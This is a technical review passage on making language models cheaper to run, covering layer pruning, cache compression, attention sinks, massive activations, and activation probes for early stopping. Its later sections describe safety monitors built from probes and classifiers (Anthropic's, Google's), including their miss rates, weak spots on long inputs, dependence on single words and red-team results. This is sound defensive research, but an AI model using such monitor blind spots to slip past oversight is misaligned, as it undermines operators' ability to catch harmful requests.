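This is 0.11 after four layers and 0.016 after thirty. By this score, the deep layers of an untrained network look more redundant than the early ones. Trained models show a similar pattern, so part of it may come from the architecture. One exception is the last layer of Llama 2 7B, which was important almost entirely because of its feed-forward block. Removing that block raised perplexity from 7.6 to 12.4, while removing the attention block raised it only to 7.7.

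The ranking also depends on the sample texts. Wang and colleagues found that the three lowest-scoring layers of Qwen3-8B were 20, 17 and 21 on books, but 2, 3 and 1 on competition mathematics. The ranking for Llama 3.1 8B was nearly the same on both. *Does the VGGT Family Need All Its Layers?* (2026) cites work by Kim and colleagues in which the objective used to assess layers substantially changed which ones looked redundant. A low score may therefore mean only that a layer isn't needed for the sample texts, which would justify skipping it on some inputs but not deleting it.

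Sharkey and colleagues define understanding as knowledge of a model's mechanisms that lets people predict its behaviour. This score doesn't meet that standard. It measures how far a layer moves a vector but not what the movement does, so nobody could have used it to predict that performance would drop more on arithmetic than on exam questions. The test for heads that attend to the start marker comes closer, because it identifies what those heads do and provides a reason the model can work without them.

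### Components that compensate for one another

Ablating heads one at a time can overstate how many are redundant, even though ablation seems to be a more direct test of redundancy. If two heads supply the same fact, removing either one alone changes nothing, so an engineer who tests them separately will conclude that both can be removed.

In 2022, Kevin Wang and colleagues traced how a small GPT-2 model completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Certain heads copy the name "Mary" to the end. When the researchers disabled those heads, other heads that had previously contributed little partly compensated. In 2023, McGrath and colleagues found a similar effect between whole attention layers and named it the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads.

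If a backup takes over from a disabled head and the output doesn't change, a researcher trying to explain the original answer may wrongly conclude that the disabled head had no part in producing it. An engineer trying to speed up the model can safely delete that head, at least on the inputs tested. But the model then needs the backup, so the earlier test of whether it could do without the backup no longer applies.

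Shrestha and colleagues therefore call their single-layer ablations "diagnostic rather than predictive". The ablations suggest which abilities a layer supports, but the researchers don't assume that the effects of removing several layers add up. Testing every combination is impractical because there are about 28 million ways to remove nine of 32 layers.

A faster procedure deletes the layer whose removal does the least harm, tests all the remaining layers again in the shortened model, and repeats. Removing nine layers this way takes 252 tests. Retesting can detect when a layer that backed up a deleted one has become essential, but the procedure can miss a good combination of deletions that starts with a harmful one. In Shrestha and colleagues' experiments, it worked better than the simpler rankings for Qwen, but not consistently for Llama or Mistral.

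*Pruning as a Cooperative Game* (2026) instead estimates the layers' contributions jointly, treating them as players in a cooperative game, the setting for which Shapley devised his rule. Llama 2 7B, cut to 5.5 billion weights with this method, averaged 52.3 per cent on eight multiple-choice tasks, compared with 50.5 per cent for an older method of removing layers. The improvement suggests that interactions between layers matter, but removing layers tends to harm multiple-choice scores less than other measures of performance.

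## Storing less of the context and using fewer bits

Batching reduces the gain from skipping layers, but it increases the gain from shrinking the key-value cache (the stored keys and values of past tokens), because each request has its own cache. When many users have long conversations at once, the chip spends most of each generation step reading these caches.

### How much memory a long context needs

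Llama 3 70B has 80 layers, 8 key-value heads per layer and 128 numbers per head. At two bytes per number, its cache for each token takes up

2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 bytes = 327,680 bytes,

or about 0.33 megabytes. A context of 128,000 tokens therefore needs 42 gigabytes, compared with about 140 gigabytes for the weights. The design is already economical, because eight attention heads share each set of keys and values. If all 64 heads in a layer had their own, the same context would need 336 gigabytes.

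Engineers can store fewer tokens, store them for fewer heads or use fewer bits per number. The table applies these options to the 42-gigabyte cache, ignoring small overheads.

| What the cache keeps | Size |
|---|---|
| Every token, every head, 16 bits | 42 GB |
| Every token for half the heads, 16 bits | 21 GB |
| Every token, every head, 4 bits | 10.5 GB |
| Every token for half the heads, 4 bits | 5.2 GB |
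| Only 1,024 tokens, every head, 16 bits | 0.34 GB |

Discarding tokens saves by far the most memory, but the model can no longer look up what they contained.

### Why deleting the first tokens breaks a model

The simplest way to discard tokens is to keep only the most recent ones. Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, tried this with Llama 2 13B on a book of 65,000 tokens. With only the latest 1,024 tokens in the cache, the model's perplexity was 5,158, so its predictions were useless. Keeping the book's first four tokens along with the latest 1,020 lowered the perplexity to 5.40.

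The opening words of a book contain little information about a page tens of thousands of tokens later. When the researchers replaced the book's first four tokens with line breaks, perplexity was still only 5.60, so the tokens' position mattered much more than their content.

Xiao and colleagues argue that softmax forces a head to put its weight somewhere even when it has nothing useful to copy, as with the heads that attend to the start marker. Spreading the weight evenly would mix unrelated content into the current token's state, so models learn to put most of the weight on a few tokens whose contribution is harmless. They call these tokens attention sinks. The first token suits this role because every later token can attend to it.

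Suppose a head gives the first token a weight of 0.9 and spreads the remaining 0.1 over a thousand others. If an engineer deletes the first token from the cache, softmax rescales the other weights to add up to one, so each becomes ten times as large and the head adds ten times as much irrelevant content. This happens in many heads and layers at once, and the model's predictions become far less accurate.

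Models benefit from a sink because of softmax, but they form their sinks in different ways. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) found that removing only the learned constant that a small GPT-2 model adds to its queries drastically weakened the sink. Llama models have no such constant but still develop sinks. According to *Before Attention Sinks Form* (2026), Llama's sink is already at full strength in the first layer measured, while Gemma's forms early and strengthens later.

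### StreamingLLM and its speed figure

Xiao and colleagues used their finding to build StreamingLLM, which always keeps the first four tokens and a window of recent ones. It numbers tokens by their position in the cache instead of the text, so positions never go beyond the range used in training. Without retraining, models from four families made stable predictions over 4 million tokens.

The models needed four sinks because they had learned to use several. Llama 2 7B had a perplexity of 3,360 with no initial tokens, 11.9 with one, 10.5 with two and 9.6 with four. The researchers suspected that the models used several sinks because the training texts had no consistent first token. They trained a small model with the same special token at the start of every text, and it needed only that token as a sink.

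The paper reports that StreamingLLM generates tokens up to 22.2 times as fast as a baseline that recomputes the keys and values of the whole window for every token. Xiao and colleagues chose this baseline because it was the only alternative with acceptable quality on such long texts. But an ordinary system with a key-value cache does not do this recomputation, and an operator could also rebuild the window only once every few hundred tokens, which would probably remove most of the advantage.

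The step-time formula gives a more useful comparison for texts that the model can handle in full. For Llama 3 70B with 128,000 tokens of context, cutting the cache from 42 to 0.34 gigabytes would make generation at most 1.3 times as fast for one user, because the chip still has to read 140 gigabytes of weights. For sixteen users at once, given enough memory, generation would be at most about 5.6 times as fast.

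StreamingLLM discards a token's keys and values once the token leaves the window, so it does not extend what the model can recall. If a user mentions an allergy in the morning and asks for a recipe in the evening, the model may have no access to the earlier message. Xiao and colleagues say that their method does not lengthen the context, and their tests did not require long recall. One used self-contained exam questions in a long sequence, and another asked only about information from 20 lines earlier.

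### The heads that look things up

A model could safely discard most of the context if only some heads needed it. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, looked for such heads with a needle-in-a-haystack test. They inserted a sentence, the needle, into a long unrelated text and asked the model a question it could answer only from the needle. One needle recommended a sandwich in Dolores Park, on a day with good weather, as the best way to spend time in San Francisco.

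As the model wrote its answer, the researchers checked where each head attended. They counted a token as copied by a head if the head gave its highest weight to that same token inside the needle. Each head's score was

retrieval score = needle tokens copied by the head ÷ tokens in the needle

averaged over about 600 tests per model, with texts of 1,000 to 50,000 tokens and the needle at different depths. Only 3 to 6 per cent of heads scored above 0.1, the threshold for a retrieval head, and 45 to 73 per cent scored exactly zero. Fine-tuned models mostly used the same retrieval heads as the models they came from.

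A high score shows only that a head attends to the right place, so Wu and colleagues also switched heads off. Switching off the 50 highest-scoring heads, about 5 per cent of the total, brought every model below 50 per cent on the needle test, while switching off 50 random heads did much less damage. A model with only some of its retrieval heads disabled might mention the sandwich but omit the park. With all of them disabled, it wrote fluent but invented answers, such as recommending the Golden Gate Bridge.

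Disabling the heads hardly affected exam and mathematics scores when the model answered immediately, but lowered them considerably when the model wrote out a chain of thought, apparently because it could no longer refer back to details of the question. A method that discards the context these heads need could therefore harm reasoning models even on short questions.

### A full cache for some heads only

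*DuoAttention* (Xiao, Tang and colleagues, 2024) uses this difference between heads to shrink the cache. It stores every token for retrieval heads. For the other heads, it stores only the attention sinks and recent tokens, as StreamingLLM does.

They did not select the heads by Wu and colleagues' score. Instead, they attached an adjustable gate α, between 0 and 1, to each key-value head and mixed two versions of its output:

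output = α × (attention to all tokens) + (1 − α) × (attention to sinks and recent tokens)

The researchers set all gates to 1 and trained only the gates, using long texts containing ten random passwords that the model had to repeat at the end. The training objective penalized large gates and any change in the model's final internal state while it repeated the passwords, so a gate stayed high only if restricting its head changed that state. After 2,000 training steps, the researchers classified heads with gates above a threshold as retrieval heads and restricted the rest.

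This procedure worked considerably better than selecting heads by their attention patterns, probably because a head can attend strongly to a token without affecting the output much. But the procedure still drew on the earlier findings. Training the gates on ordinary text gave worse results than training them on a retrieval task, and restricting heads to only recent tokens or only sinks made it harder to identify the right heads.

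Llama 2 7B needed a full cache for a quarter of its attention heads, and Llama 3 8B needed one for half. The difference may arise because several heads in Llama 3 share each set of keys and values, so the system must keep the whole set if any one of them needs it. The savings were largest for very long contexts. Memory use fell by a factor of up to 2.55 for Llama 2 and 1.67 for Llama 3. Generation was up to 2.18 and 1.50 times as fast, and prompt processing was up to 1.73 and 1.63 times as fast.

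On the needle test, the restricted Llama 3 8B still found the answer in texts of about a million tokens. The table compares methods on shorter tasks, using Llama 3 70B with half the cache. H2O and TOVA discard tokens based on how much attention the tokens receive. MBPP is a set of programming problems, and MT-Bench scores conversations out of ten.

| Method | MMLU | MBPP | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
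| Full cache | 79.38% | 47.85% | 8.93 |
| DuoAttention | 79.35% | 47.09% | 9.14 |
| TOVA | 79.15% | 36.09% | 7.96 |
| H2O | 79.26% | 32.12% | 7.16 |
| StreamingLLM | 77.46% | 5.57% | 5.41 |

As with layer removal, multiple-choice scores don't show most of the damage. StreamingLLM lost two points on MMLU and nearly all its ability to write working programs. DuoAttention lost almost nothing on either, which is good evidence that it restricts the right heads. However, the researchers did not test it on long written reasoning. They also chose the heads using a task that requires exact copying, so heads that combine scattered information without copying it might look dispensable.

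DuoAttention can be combined with quantization. With 8-bit weights and a 4-bit cache, Llama 3 8B could handle 3.3 million tokens on a single 80-gigabyte chip, 6.4 times as many as with neither method. Most of that gain came from quantization, since using 4 bits instead of 16 shrinks the cache fourfold, while restricting half the heads halves it.

### Very large activations

Quantization works badly when a few numbers are much larger than the rest. A common way to store a group of numbers in 8 bits is to space the permitted values evenly, with

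step = largest absolute value ÷ 127

*Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) examines the residual stream of LLaMA 2 7B on a short text. Among about 40,000 numbers, the largest magnitude was 2,622 and the median was 0.2. If all of them were rounded using one scale, the step would be about 21. Every number with a magnitude below about 10 would then become zero, leaving only about 100 nonzero.

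These massive activations, as Sun and colleagues call them, occur in predictable places. In LLaMA 2 7B they were always in the same two of the vector's 4,096 dimensions, and only at the first token and the first full stop or line break. They appeared abruptly in the second layer and stayed nearly constant until the thirtieth.

The researchers tested what the numbers did by changing them at the layer where they first appeared. Setting just four of them to zero destroyed the model's ability to predict text and cut its average accuracy on five tasks from 69 to 37 per cent. Setting them to their average over other texts left accuracy and perplexity almost unchanged. The numbers therefore act as constants that the model needs, and don't store information about the text.

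Massive activations are also connected to attention sinks. Once they appeared, attention concentrated on the tokens that contained them, and those tokens contributed nearly the same vector to every later token. Sun and colleagues concluded that the model was using ordinary tokens to supply a constant that its architecture lacked. When they gave each attention head in a small GPT-2 model a learned key and value unconnected to any token, the model performed just as well and developed no massive activations.

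Because the large activations are few and stay in known places, an engineer can keep them at high precision and store everything else in fewer bits. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) describes two ways to do this. One leaves the affected parts of the model unquantized, and the other processes a fixed prefix at full precision so that the large activations occur there. The choice of format also matters at 16 bits. Some of Gemma 3's activations exceeded 65,536, which is too large for one common 16-bit format, and turned into infinities.

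*Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a single number in the input to one feed-forward block controls whether a token develops massive activations. The number's position is fixed for each model. This might let engineers predict massive activations instead of searching for them.

Engineers can sometimes use fewer bits without knowing what a model's large numbers do, or even where they are. In 2022, Dettmers and colleagues handled a different kind of outlier, positions in the vector that are large for many tokens. Their method detects these positions by size and computes them in 16 bits. Giving each token its own scale also limits the damage from spikes to the few tokens that have them. For weights, some number formats give each small group its own scale. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes two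 open models that store more than 90 per cent of their weights this way. Each group of 32 four-bit numbers shares one eight-bit scale, which works out to 4.25 bits per weight. An unusually large weight can then distort only the 31 others in its group. The larger model has 117 billion weights, which would need 234 gigabytes at 16 bits each, but it fits on one 80-gigabyte chip.

### Learned sinks in gpt-oss

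The gpt-oss models also have an attention sink built into the softmax. If xᵢ is a head's score for token i, the token's weight is

weightᵢ = exp(xᵢ) ÷ (exp(b) + Σ exp(xⱼ))

where b is a number that each head learns in training. When every score is far below b, the weights add up to almost nothing, so the head can leave the token's state alone without relying on the first token.

OpenAI compares the design to attention sinks and to "off-by-one attention", a 2023 proposal by Evan Miller that amounts to setting b to zero. OpenAI links the change to research on what attention heads do, but the model card doesn't report how it arrived at the design or how much the change helped. In Xiao and colleagues' experiments with StreamingLLM, a small model with b fixed at zero still relied on its first few tokens.

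Every second layer attends only to the latest 128 tokens, a pattern that OpenAI traces to GPT-3. This nearly halves the cache, to about 5 gigabytes for the larger model at its full context length of 131,072 tokens. The learned term saves no memory by itself. As a built-in sink, it is likely to be most useful in the restricted layers, which soon can no longer attend to the first token.

These models still have ordinary sinks. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) found that attention to the first token in the smaller model rose and fell from layer to layer. This is probably because only the unrestricted layers can still attend to that token. The paper suggests that the model still uses massive activations because its built-in sink has no value vector and so can't supply a constant, whereas the learned key and value in Sun and colleagues' experiment could.

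### Gated attention in Qwen models

Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, report a change to attention by Alibaba's Qwen team and university researchers. After a head has mixed the values, the model multiplies each number in the result by a gate between 0 and 1:

gated output = output × sigmoid(W × state of the current token)

When the gate is near zero, the head adds almost nothing, whatever its attention weights are. The team compared more than 30 variants in models with 15 billion and 1.7 billion parameters. The table shows the effect of the best variant in the larger model.

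| | Without gate | With gate |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 6.03 | 5.76 |
| MMLU | 58.8% | 60.8% |
| Attention to the first token | 46.7% | 4.8% |
| Largest activation, averaged over layers | 1,053 | 94 |

The gate slowed the model by less than 2 per cent. It also improved predictions, made training more stable and reduced the performance lost when the researchers extended the context. After they extended the 1.7-billion-weight models from 32,000 to 128,000 tokens, the gated version scored 58.8 on a long-context benchmark at 128,000 tokens, and the ungated version scored 31.7. Before the extension, the two had scored almost the same at 32,000 tokens, so sinks may do little harm within the length used in training.

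Qiu and colleagues say they found the gate by systematically comparing variants. They had noticed that gates in earlier designs seemed to help for reasons nobody had isolated, and they examined attention sinks afterwards to explain why their best variant worked. They acknowledge that Bondarenko and colleagues had tested gated attention in 2023 on smaller text and image models. Bondarenko and colleagues wanted to remove outliers that interfere with quantization, and in their subtitle they describe the method as "helping attention heads do nothing". An explanation of what heads do had therefore already led to a similar design.

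The experiments also show that a model can have sinks without massive activations. When the team applied the gate to the values before the head mixed them, the largest activation fell to 125, but the first token still received 30 per cent of the attention.

The published version of *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* says the Qwen3-Next models use the gate. *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next* (2026), an LMSYS post about software for running the models, reports that gated attention stayed in the design from Qwen3.5 through Qwen3.8. The gate may not have removed sinks completely, since *Before Attention Sinks Form* describes Qwen3.6 as repeatedly entering and leaving sink-like states.

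### Sparse attention in DeepSeek models

The Chinese company DeepSeek (2025) took another approach in its open model DeepSeek-V3.2. The model keeps every past token in its cache but reads only 2,048 of them at each step, which is 1.6 per cent of a 128,000-token context. A small component, the indexer, chooses them by scoring each past token s against the current token t:

scoreₜₛ = Σⱼ wₜⱼ × ReLU(qₜⱼ · kₛ)

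Here j runs over the indexer's few heads, and q, k and w are its own queries, keys and weights. The scoring resembles ordinary attention but takes much less compute, partly because it can use 8-bit numbers.

DeepSeek started from an existing model with full attention. For 1,000 steps, it froze the model and trained only the indexer to predict the combined attention that the model's heads gave each token. It then switched on the selection and trained the whole model for 15,000 steps, on 944 billion tokens. The resulting model performed about as well as its predecessor on short-context and long-context tasks, and scored four points higher on one independent long-context test. DeepSeek reports a significant speed-up on long contexts, based on measurements of its deployed service.

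The system makes a new selection for every token, so the model can return to a passage it has skipped for a long time, which StreamingLLM cannot do. The system must keep the tokens it skips, since it may select them later, so it saves reading and arithmetic but not storage.

DeepSeek presents the method as a way to make attention more efficient on long texts, and its description cites no research on sinks or retrieval heads. The company's earlier design, *Native Sparse Attention* (2025), emphasizes a good match with the hardware. The indexer learns from the model's internal attention weights, but nobody has to interpret them. The method also doesn't distinguish retrieval heads from other heads, since all the heads in a layer read the same 2,048 tokens. Sharing these tokens lets the chip fetch each cache entry once for all the heads.

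The indexer still has to score every past token for each new one, so its computation grows with the square of the text's length. *LongCat Sparse Attention* (2026) states that on sufficiently long texts, the indexer can need more computation than the attention it is meant to speed up. *IndexCache* (2026) reduces this computation by reusing token selections across layers.

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reduces storage as well. Some of its layers merge the cache entries of several neighbouring tokens into one, then select among the merged entries, and also keep a small window of recent tokens in full. Others compress the context more heavily. At a million tokens, according to Hugging Face's *DeepSeek-V4*, the larger version needs 27 per cent of the arithmetic per token and 10 per cent of the cache that DeepSeek-V3.2 needs. Its cache is about 2 per cent the size of one with eight key-value heads at 16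 bits, as in Llama 3 70B.

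## Reading a result from activations instead of generating text

Smaller caches and lower precision reduce the computing resources needed to generate each token. Generating fewer tokens also saves resources. If a model's activations already contain the result an operator wants, such as whether a request is dangerous or which answer the model will give, a probe can read it without the model writing it out.

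The simplest probe computes

probability = σ(w · a + b)

where a is the activation at some layer, w is a learned vector of the same length, b is a learned constant and σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Training sets w and b from labelled examples.

### What a probe costs

Each activation vector in Llama 3.3 70B has 8,192 numbers, so the dot product w · a takes about 16,000 arithmetic operations. Generating one token takes about 140 billion operations, two for each of the model's weights. The chip also has to fetch 140 gigabytes of weights for each generation step, while the probe's weights take up 16 kilobytes.

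This comparison assumes that the model is already processing the text, as a chatbot does with a user's request. An operator who wants only a label still has to run the model over the text. In *Two-dimensional early exit optimisation of LLM inference*, Hůla, Adamczyk and colleagues (2026) reduce that processing for a model that sorts reviews by sentiment. Their system feeds in one sentence at a time, uses more layers as it goes, and stops once small classifiers attached to the layers have accumulated enough confidence in one label. On the simpler tasks, this gave a further speed-up of 1.4 to 2.3 times over the best possible exit at a middle layer. They calculated the speed-up by counting sentences passing through layers and did not measure time.

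### Detecting high-stakes conversations

In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) compared probes with language models that read the same conversations. The task was to detect conversations, such as requests for medical or investment advice, in which a model's output could lead to serious harm. They trained the probes on examples written by GPT-4o and tested them on six datasets from other sources.

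A conversation has one activation per token, so the probe needs a way to combine them. The attention probe learns a second vector, q, that determines how much each token counts:

score = Σ αᵢ (w · aᵢ), where αᵢ = exp(q · aᵢ) ÷ Σ exp(q · aⱼ)

When compared on a random pair of conversations, one high-stakes and one ordinary, the best probes scored the high-stakes one higher more than 91 per cent of the time. Monitors made from language models with 8 to 12 billion weights performed comparably but needed about a million times as much computation.

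The probe did less well when false alarms had to be rare. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 1 per cent of ordinary conversations, it caught 43 per cent of the high-stakes ones, compared with 55 per cent for the best language model. If 1,000 of 100,000 conversations were high-stakes, the probe would catch 430 and raise 990 false alarms, so fewer than a third of its alarms would be correct. That is too inaccurate for blocking users automatically, but it may be good enough for choosing which conversations to examine more closely.

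McKenzie and colleagues therefore tested a cascade, in which the probe scores every conversation and a language model checks only the doubtful ones. They sent the model the conversations whose probe scores were closest to the median, then averaged the two scores. With a fine-tuned model of 8 billion weights checking 40 per cent of conversations, the cascade did as well as that model alone checking all of them. However, the median was a natural dividing line because half of the test conversations were high-stakes. Such conversations are rarer in real traffic, so the median would fall among ordinary ones, and an operator would have to choose a different range of scores to check.

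### Anthropic's two-stage classifier

Anthropic uses the same idea to screen for requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Its first system, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), used separate language models to check inputs and outputs, which added 23.7 per cent to the compute used for inference. In *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), Cunningham, Wei and colleagues replaced most of this checking with a linear probe on the protected model's activations. They calculate that a probe on every layer of Gemma 3 27B, an open model, would take about 377,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a separate classifier with 4 billion weights.

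The probe has to give a score after every token, but each training label covers a whole exchange. If two exchanges start identically and only one becomes harmful, ordinary training pushes the probe towards 50 per cent on the harmless opening they share. Cunningham and colleagues instead average the probe's scores over the last 16 tokens to get z̄ₜ, then multiply each token's training error by

weightₜ = exp(z̄ₜ) ÷ Σ exp(z̄ₛ)

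A confident false alarm then counts for far more than tokens that look harmless. The averaging also keeps a single odd token from triggering an alarm.

In the finished system, the probe monitors every exchange with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and sends about 5.5 per cent of traffic to a classifier fine-tuned from the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. The final score is 0.55 times the probe score plus 0.45 times the classifier score. The table compares this design with its predecessors.

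| System | Relative cost | Real requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150% | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a larger classifier | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The last step cut compute eightfold by replacing the small classifier with a probe that uses almost none, and by sending less traffic to the larger classifier. The small classifier had screened all traffic and used about 77 per cent of the compute, while the larger one had checked about 10 per cent of traffic and used the rest. The larger one now checks 5.5 per cent, so the total compute is about 0.23 × 5.5 ÷ 10, or 13 per cent of what it was.

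The probe-based system refused slightly more real requests than the two designs before it. In a separate test, the probe alone flagged more harmless scientific requests than the language-model classifiers. Testers who tried to defeat the complete system found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts, compared with five in 569,000 for the design with two classifiers. They found too few weaknesses to show that the probe improved security, but there is no sign that the probe reduced it.

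The probe uses less compute, and combining it with a classifier also corrected more mistakes than combining two classifiers. This is because the probe's scores were less strongly correlated with the small classifier's scores than two language-model classifiers' scores were with each other, although all of them learned from similar data.

### When inputs differ from the training data

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes Google DeepMind's work on detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. The team trained most of its probes only on short inputs, because activations for inputs of up to a million tokens don't fit in the memory of the chips used for training. The table compares some of these probes with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model prompted to do the same job. The weighted error covers several more kinds of input and counts a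 false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack.

| Classifier | False alarms, ordinary short requests | Missed attacks, short inputs | Missed attacks, long inputs | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3% | 8.6% | 6.1% | 2.0% |
| Linear probe | 1.05% | 13.7% | 99.1% | 6.2% |
| Attention probe | 0.3% | 10.0% | 87.9% | 3.5% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long inputs | 0.6% | 9.4% | 1.3% | 2.4% |
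| Attention probe with windows | 0.7% | 8.6% | 3.0% | 2.6% |

The linear probe was reasonably accurate on short inputs and almost useless on long ones. It averages its scores over all tokens, so a short relevant passage in a very long input has little effect on the result. Training on long inputs solved the problem but made training 22 times as expensive. The researchers' alternative scores every window of ten tokens and keeps the highest score. Trained only on short inputs, it worked nearly as well as the linear probe trained on long ones.

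Taking a maximum makes false alarms more likely on longer inputs, because the probe has more chances to raise one. One variant caught every attack in long inputs but wrongly flagged 82 per cent of harmless long inputs. No design was best on every kind of input, so an operator can't assume that good results on one kind will carry over to another.

McKenzie and colleagues found that adding as few as 32 labelled conversations from the intended setting improved their probe. With enough of them, the probe outperformed the best prompted language model. They did not give the fine-tuned language models the same extra examples, which might have improved those models too.

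Kramár and colleagues also tested a cascade, in which a probe sends uncertain cases to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The cascade had a lower error than Flash alone at roughly a fiftieth of the cost, although the error bars are wide and mostly overlap. Google used these findings when it deployed probes in Gemini.

Building such a classifier takes only a little interpretability. Engineers rely on the finding that a simple probe can often read a concept from a model's activations, but they don't need to know how the model computes that concept or whether it uses it. McKenzie and colleagues' probe flagged a harmless question about collecting a food delivery through emergency exit doors, and stopped flagging it when they removed the word "emergency". A probe's score doesn't show whether the probe depends on a particular word. Kramár and colleagues automated part of the design work with AlphaEvolve, a program-search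 system that generated about 2,500 probe designs, one of which did about as well as the researchers' own.

### Ending a chain of thought

Reasoning models often keep writing after they have reached their final answer. Stopping them at that point avoids generating the remaining tokens. It also avoids the problem that batching causes for layer skipping, because a finished request leaves the batch and another can take its place.

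Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, trained a probe to decide when a model should stop reasoning. They divided chains of thought into sections that each contained an intermediate answer, and another model marked those answers right or wrong. The probe learned to predict whether each answer was marked right from the last layer's activation at the end of its section. They then cut each chain at the first answer to which the probe gave a high enough probability of being right.

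They tested the rule on competition mathematics with a model with 8 billion weights. At a threshold of 0.85, it saved 24 per cent of tokens, and accuracy fell from 88.6 to 88.2 per cent. At 0.9, it saved 19 per cent with no loss of accuracy. Stopping every chain after a fixed number of intermediate answers was up to 5 percentage points less accurate for the same number of tokens.

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict which of four options a model would finally choose. On MMLU exam questions, which mostly test recall, the probes could often identify DeepSeek-R1's choice almost as soon as it began to reason. On GPQA, which has graduate-level science questions, the probes' accuracy started near chance and rose gradually as the model worked. A plain linear probe on a single token's activation did little better than chance throughout, so the researchers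 used attention probes, which combine activations from many tokens. Because the probe's output is the predicted option, the system doesn't need to generate even a short answer.

Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, looked for the point in a chain of thought where the model settles on an answer. They cut each chain after every sentence, made the model answer immediately and recorded its confidence. Confidence usually jumped at a single sentence, often around the middle of the chain, and then stayed high, even when the model later questioned its answer. They trained a probe to detect when the answer was settled, so that a system could stop reasoning without forcing a trial answer after each sentence.

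They call the text after the jump "epiphenomenal", meaning it has little or no effect on the answer. One of their tests suggests this is too strong, because altering half the numbers in that text changed the answer in 28 per cent of runs. Altering numbers in the earlier text was more damaging, but in that test they also removed everything after the jump, so the model had no later text in which to correct the errors.

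The table shows what these probes saved.

| Source | Model and task | Tokens saved | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | R1-Distill-Llama-8B, mathematics | 24% | 88.2%, down from 88.6% |
| Boppana and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1, MMLU | 68% | 97% of original |
| Boppana and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1, GPQA | 50% | 97% of original |
| Scalena and colleagues | gpt-oss-20b, mathematics | 26% | 98% of original |
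| Scalena and colleagues | gpt-oss-20b, logic puzzles | 6% | 86%, down from 97% |

The savings were largest on questions that needed little reasoning. When Scalena and colleagues applied a probe trained on mathematics to the logic puzzles, it saved 6 per cent of tokens but lowered accuracy by 11 points. Zhang and colleagues also found that probes transferred poorly between logic and mathematics. By contrast, *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) reports that one general probe did nearly as well as probes trained for each task, and that probes could save 500 tokens per question on a small model while reducing accuracy by less than 2 per cent.

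### Comparison with confidence in the output

Beating a fixed cut-off is a modest achievement, because an operator can also use the model's output probabilities to decide when to stop. A method called DEER pauses at points where the reasoning changes direction and has the model write a trial answer. As *The Zero-Step Thinking* (2025) explains, it stops if

confidence = average over the answer's tokens of the highest predicted probability

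exceeds a threshold. This requires no labelled data, no training and no access to activations.

Hůla and colleagues report that DEER shortens chains of thought by 19 to 80 per cent. Such savings are comparable only if researchers treat the tokens in trial answers the same way. *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning* (2026) subtracts these tokens from the savings and notes that two earlier papers left them out.

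*LYNX* (2025) found that its learned stopping rule matched or beat DEER in all but one setting. According to *When Is Thinking Enough?* (2026), the Qwen3 models tend to be overconfident in their trial answers, and checking whether the model ended its reasoning on its own after a trial answer was more accurate than using its confidence.

A probe's clearest advantage is that checking it takes almost no compute, while each trial answer takes extra tokens and may require the system to process the reasoning again. *When Does Learning to Stop Help?* (2026) counted that reprocessing and found that a rule requesting trial answers at up to 14 points used more compute than letting the model finish. A linear probe, which requested only one answer at the end, saved 9.5 per cent on mathematics problems, against 7.1 per cent for a fixed token budget, but it saved less than the fixed budget on a set of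 harder exam questions. If the system can keep the reasoning in its cache, trial answers take little compute and the probe loses most of this advantage.

When a system generates several chains and takes a majority vote, even simpler alternatives can work better. *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?* (2026) compared generating fewer chains with rules that stop unpromising chains when confidence drops. With half the full compute, generating fewer chains gave 90.0 per cent accuracy and the best stopping rule gave 88.4 per cent. The experiment did not include probes, but a probe for such a system would need to beat the same baseline.

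### What a stopping probe detects

A probe that predicts whether an answer is right may partly be detecting how hard the question is. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) tested this early in the reasoning, before the model had stated an answer. Once the prediction accounted for difficulty, answer length and output confidence, activations added little to comparisons between different questions. They still helped separate right from wrong answers to the same question, so difficulty can't fully explain the result.

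A probe could also be detecting what the model is about to write instead of what it has decided. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) followed Boppana and colleagues' procedure with a smaller model and a probe limited to 64 tokens, and did not find the final answer early in the reasoning. Just before the model first mentioned an option it would later reject, the probe identified that option 79 per cent of the time and the final answer only 30 per cent. The paper doesn't treat this as evidence about reasoning models in general, because one of the control tests failed, and it doesn't claim to contradict the earlier result, because its probe was weaker.

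The probe can be used to stop a chain without settling these questions, as long as it predicts reliably enough whether further text would change the answer. Lee, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model*, show what a fuller account would involve. They trained a model on an arithmetic puzzle and traced how it checked its own solutions. Disabling as few as three attention heads stopped the checking. This work identifies components the model needs to produce information about correctness, while Zhang and colleagues' probe shows that such information is present.

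### Adding a vector instead of text

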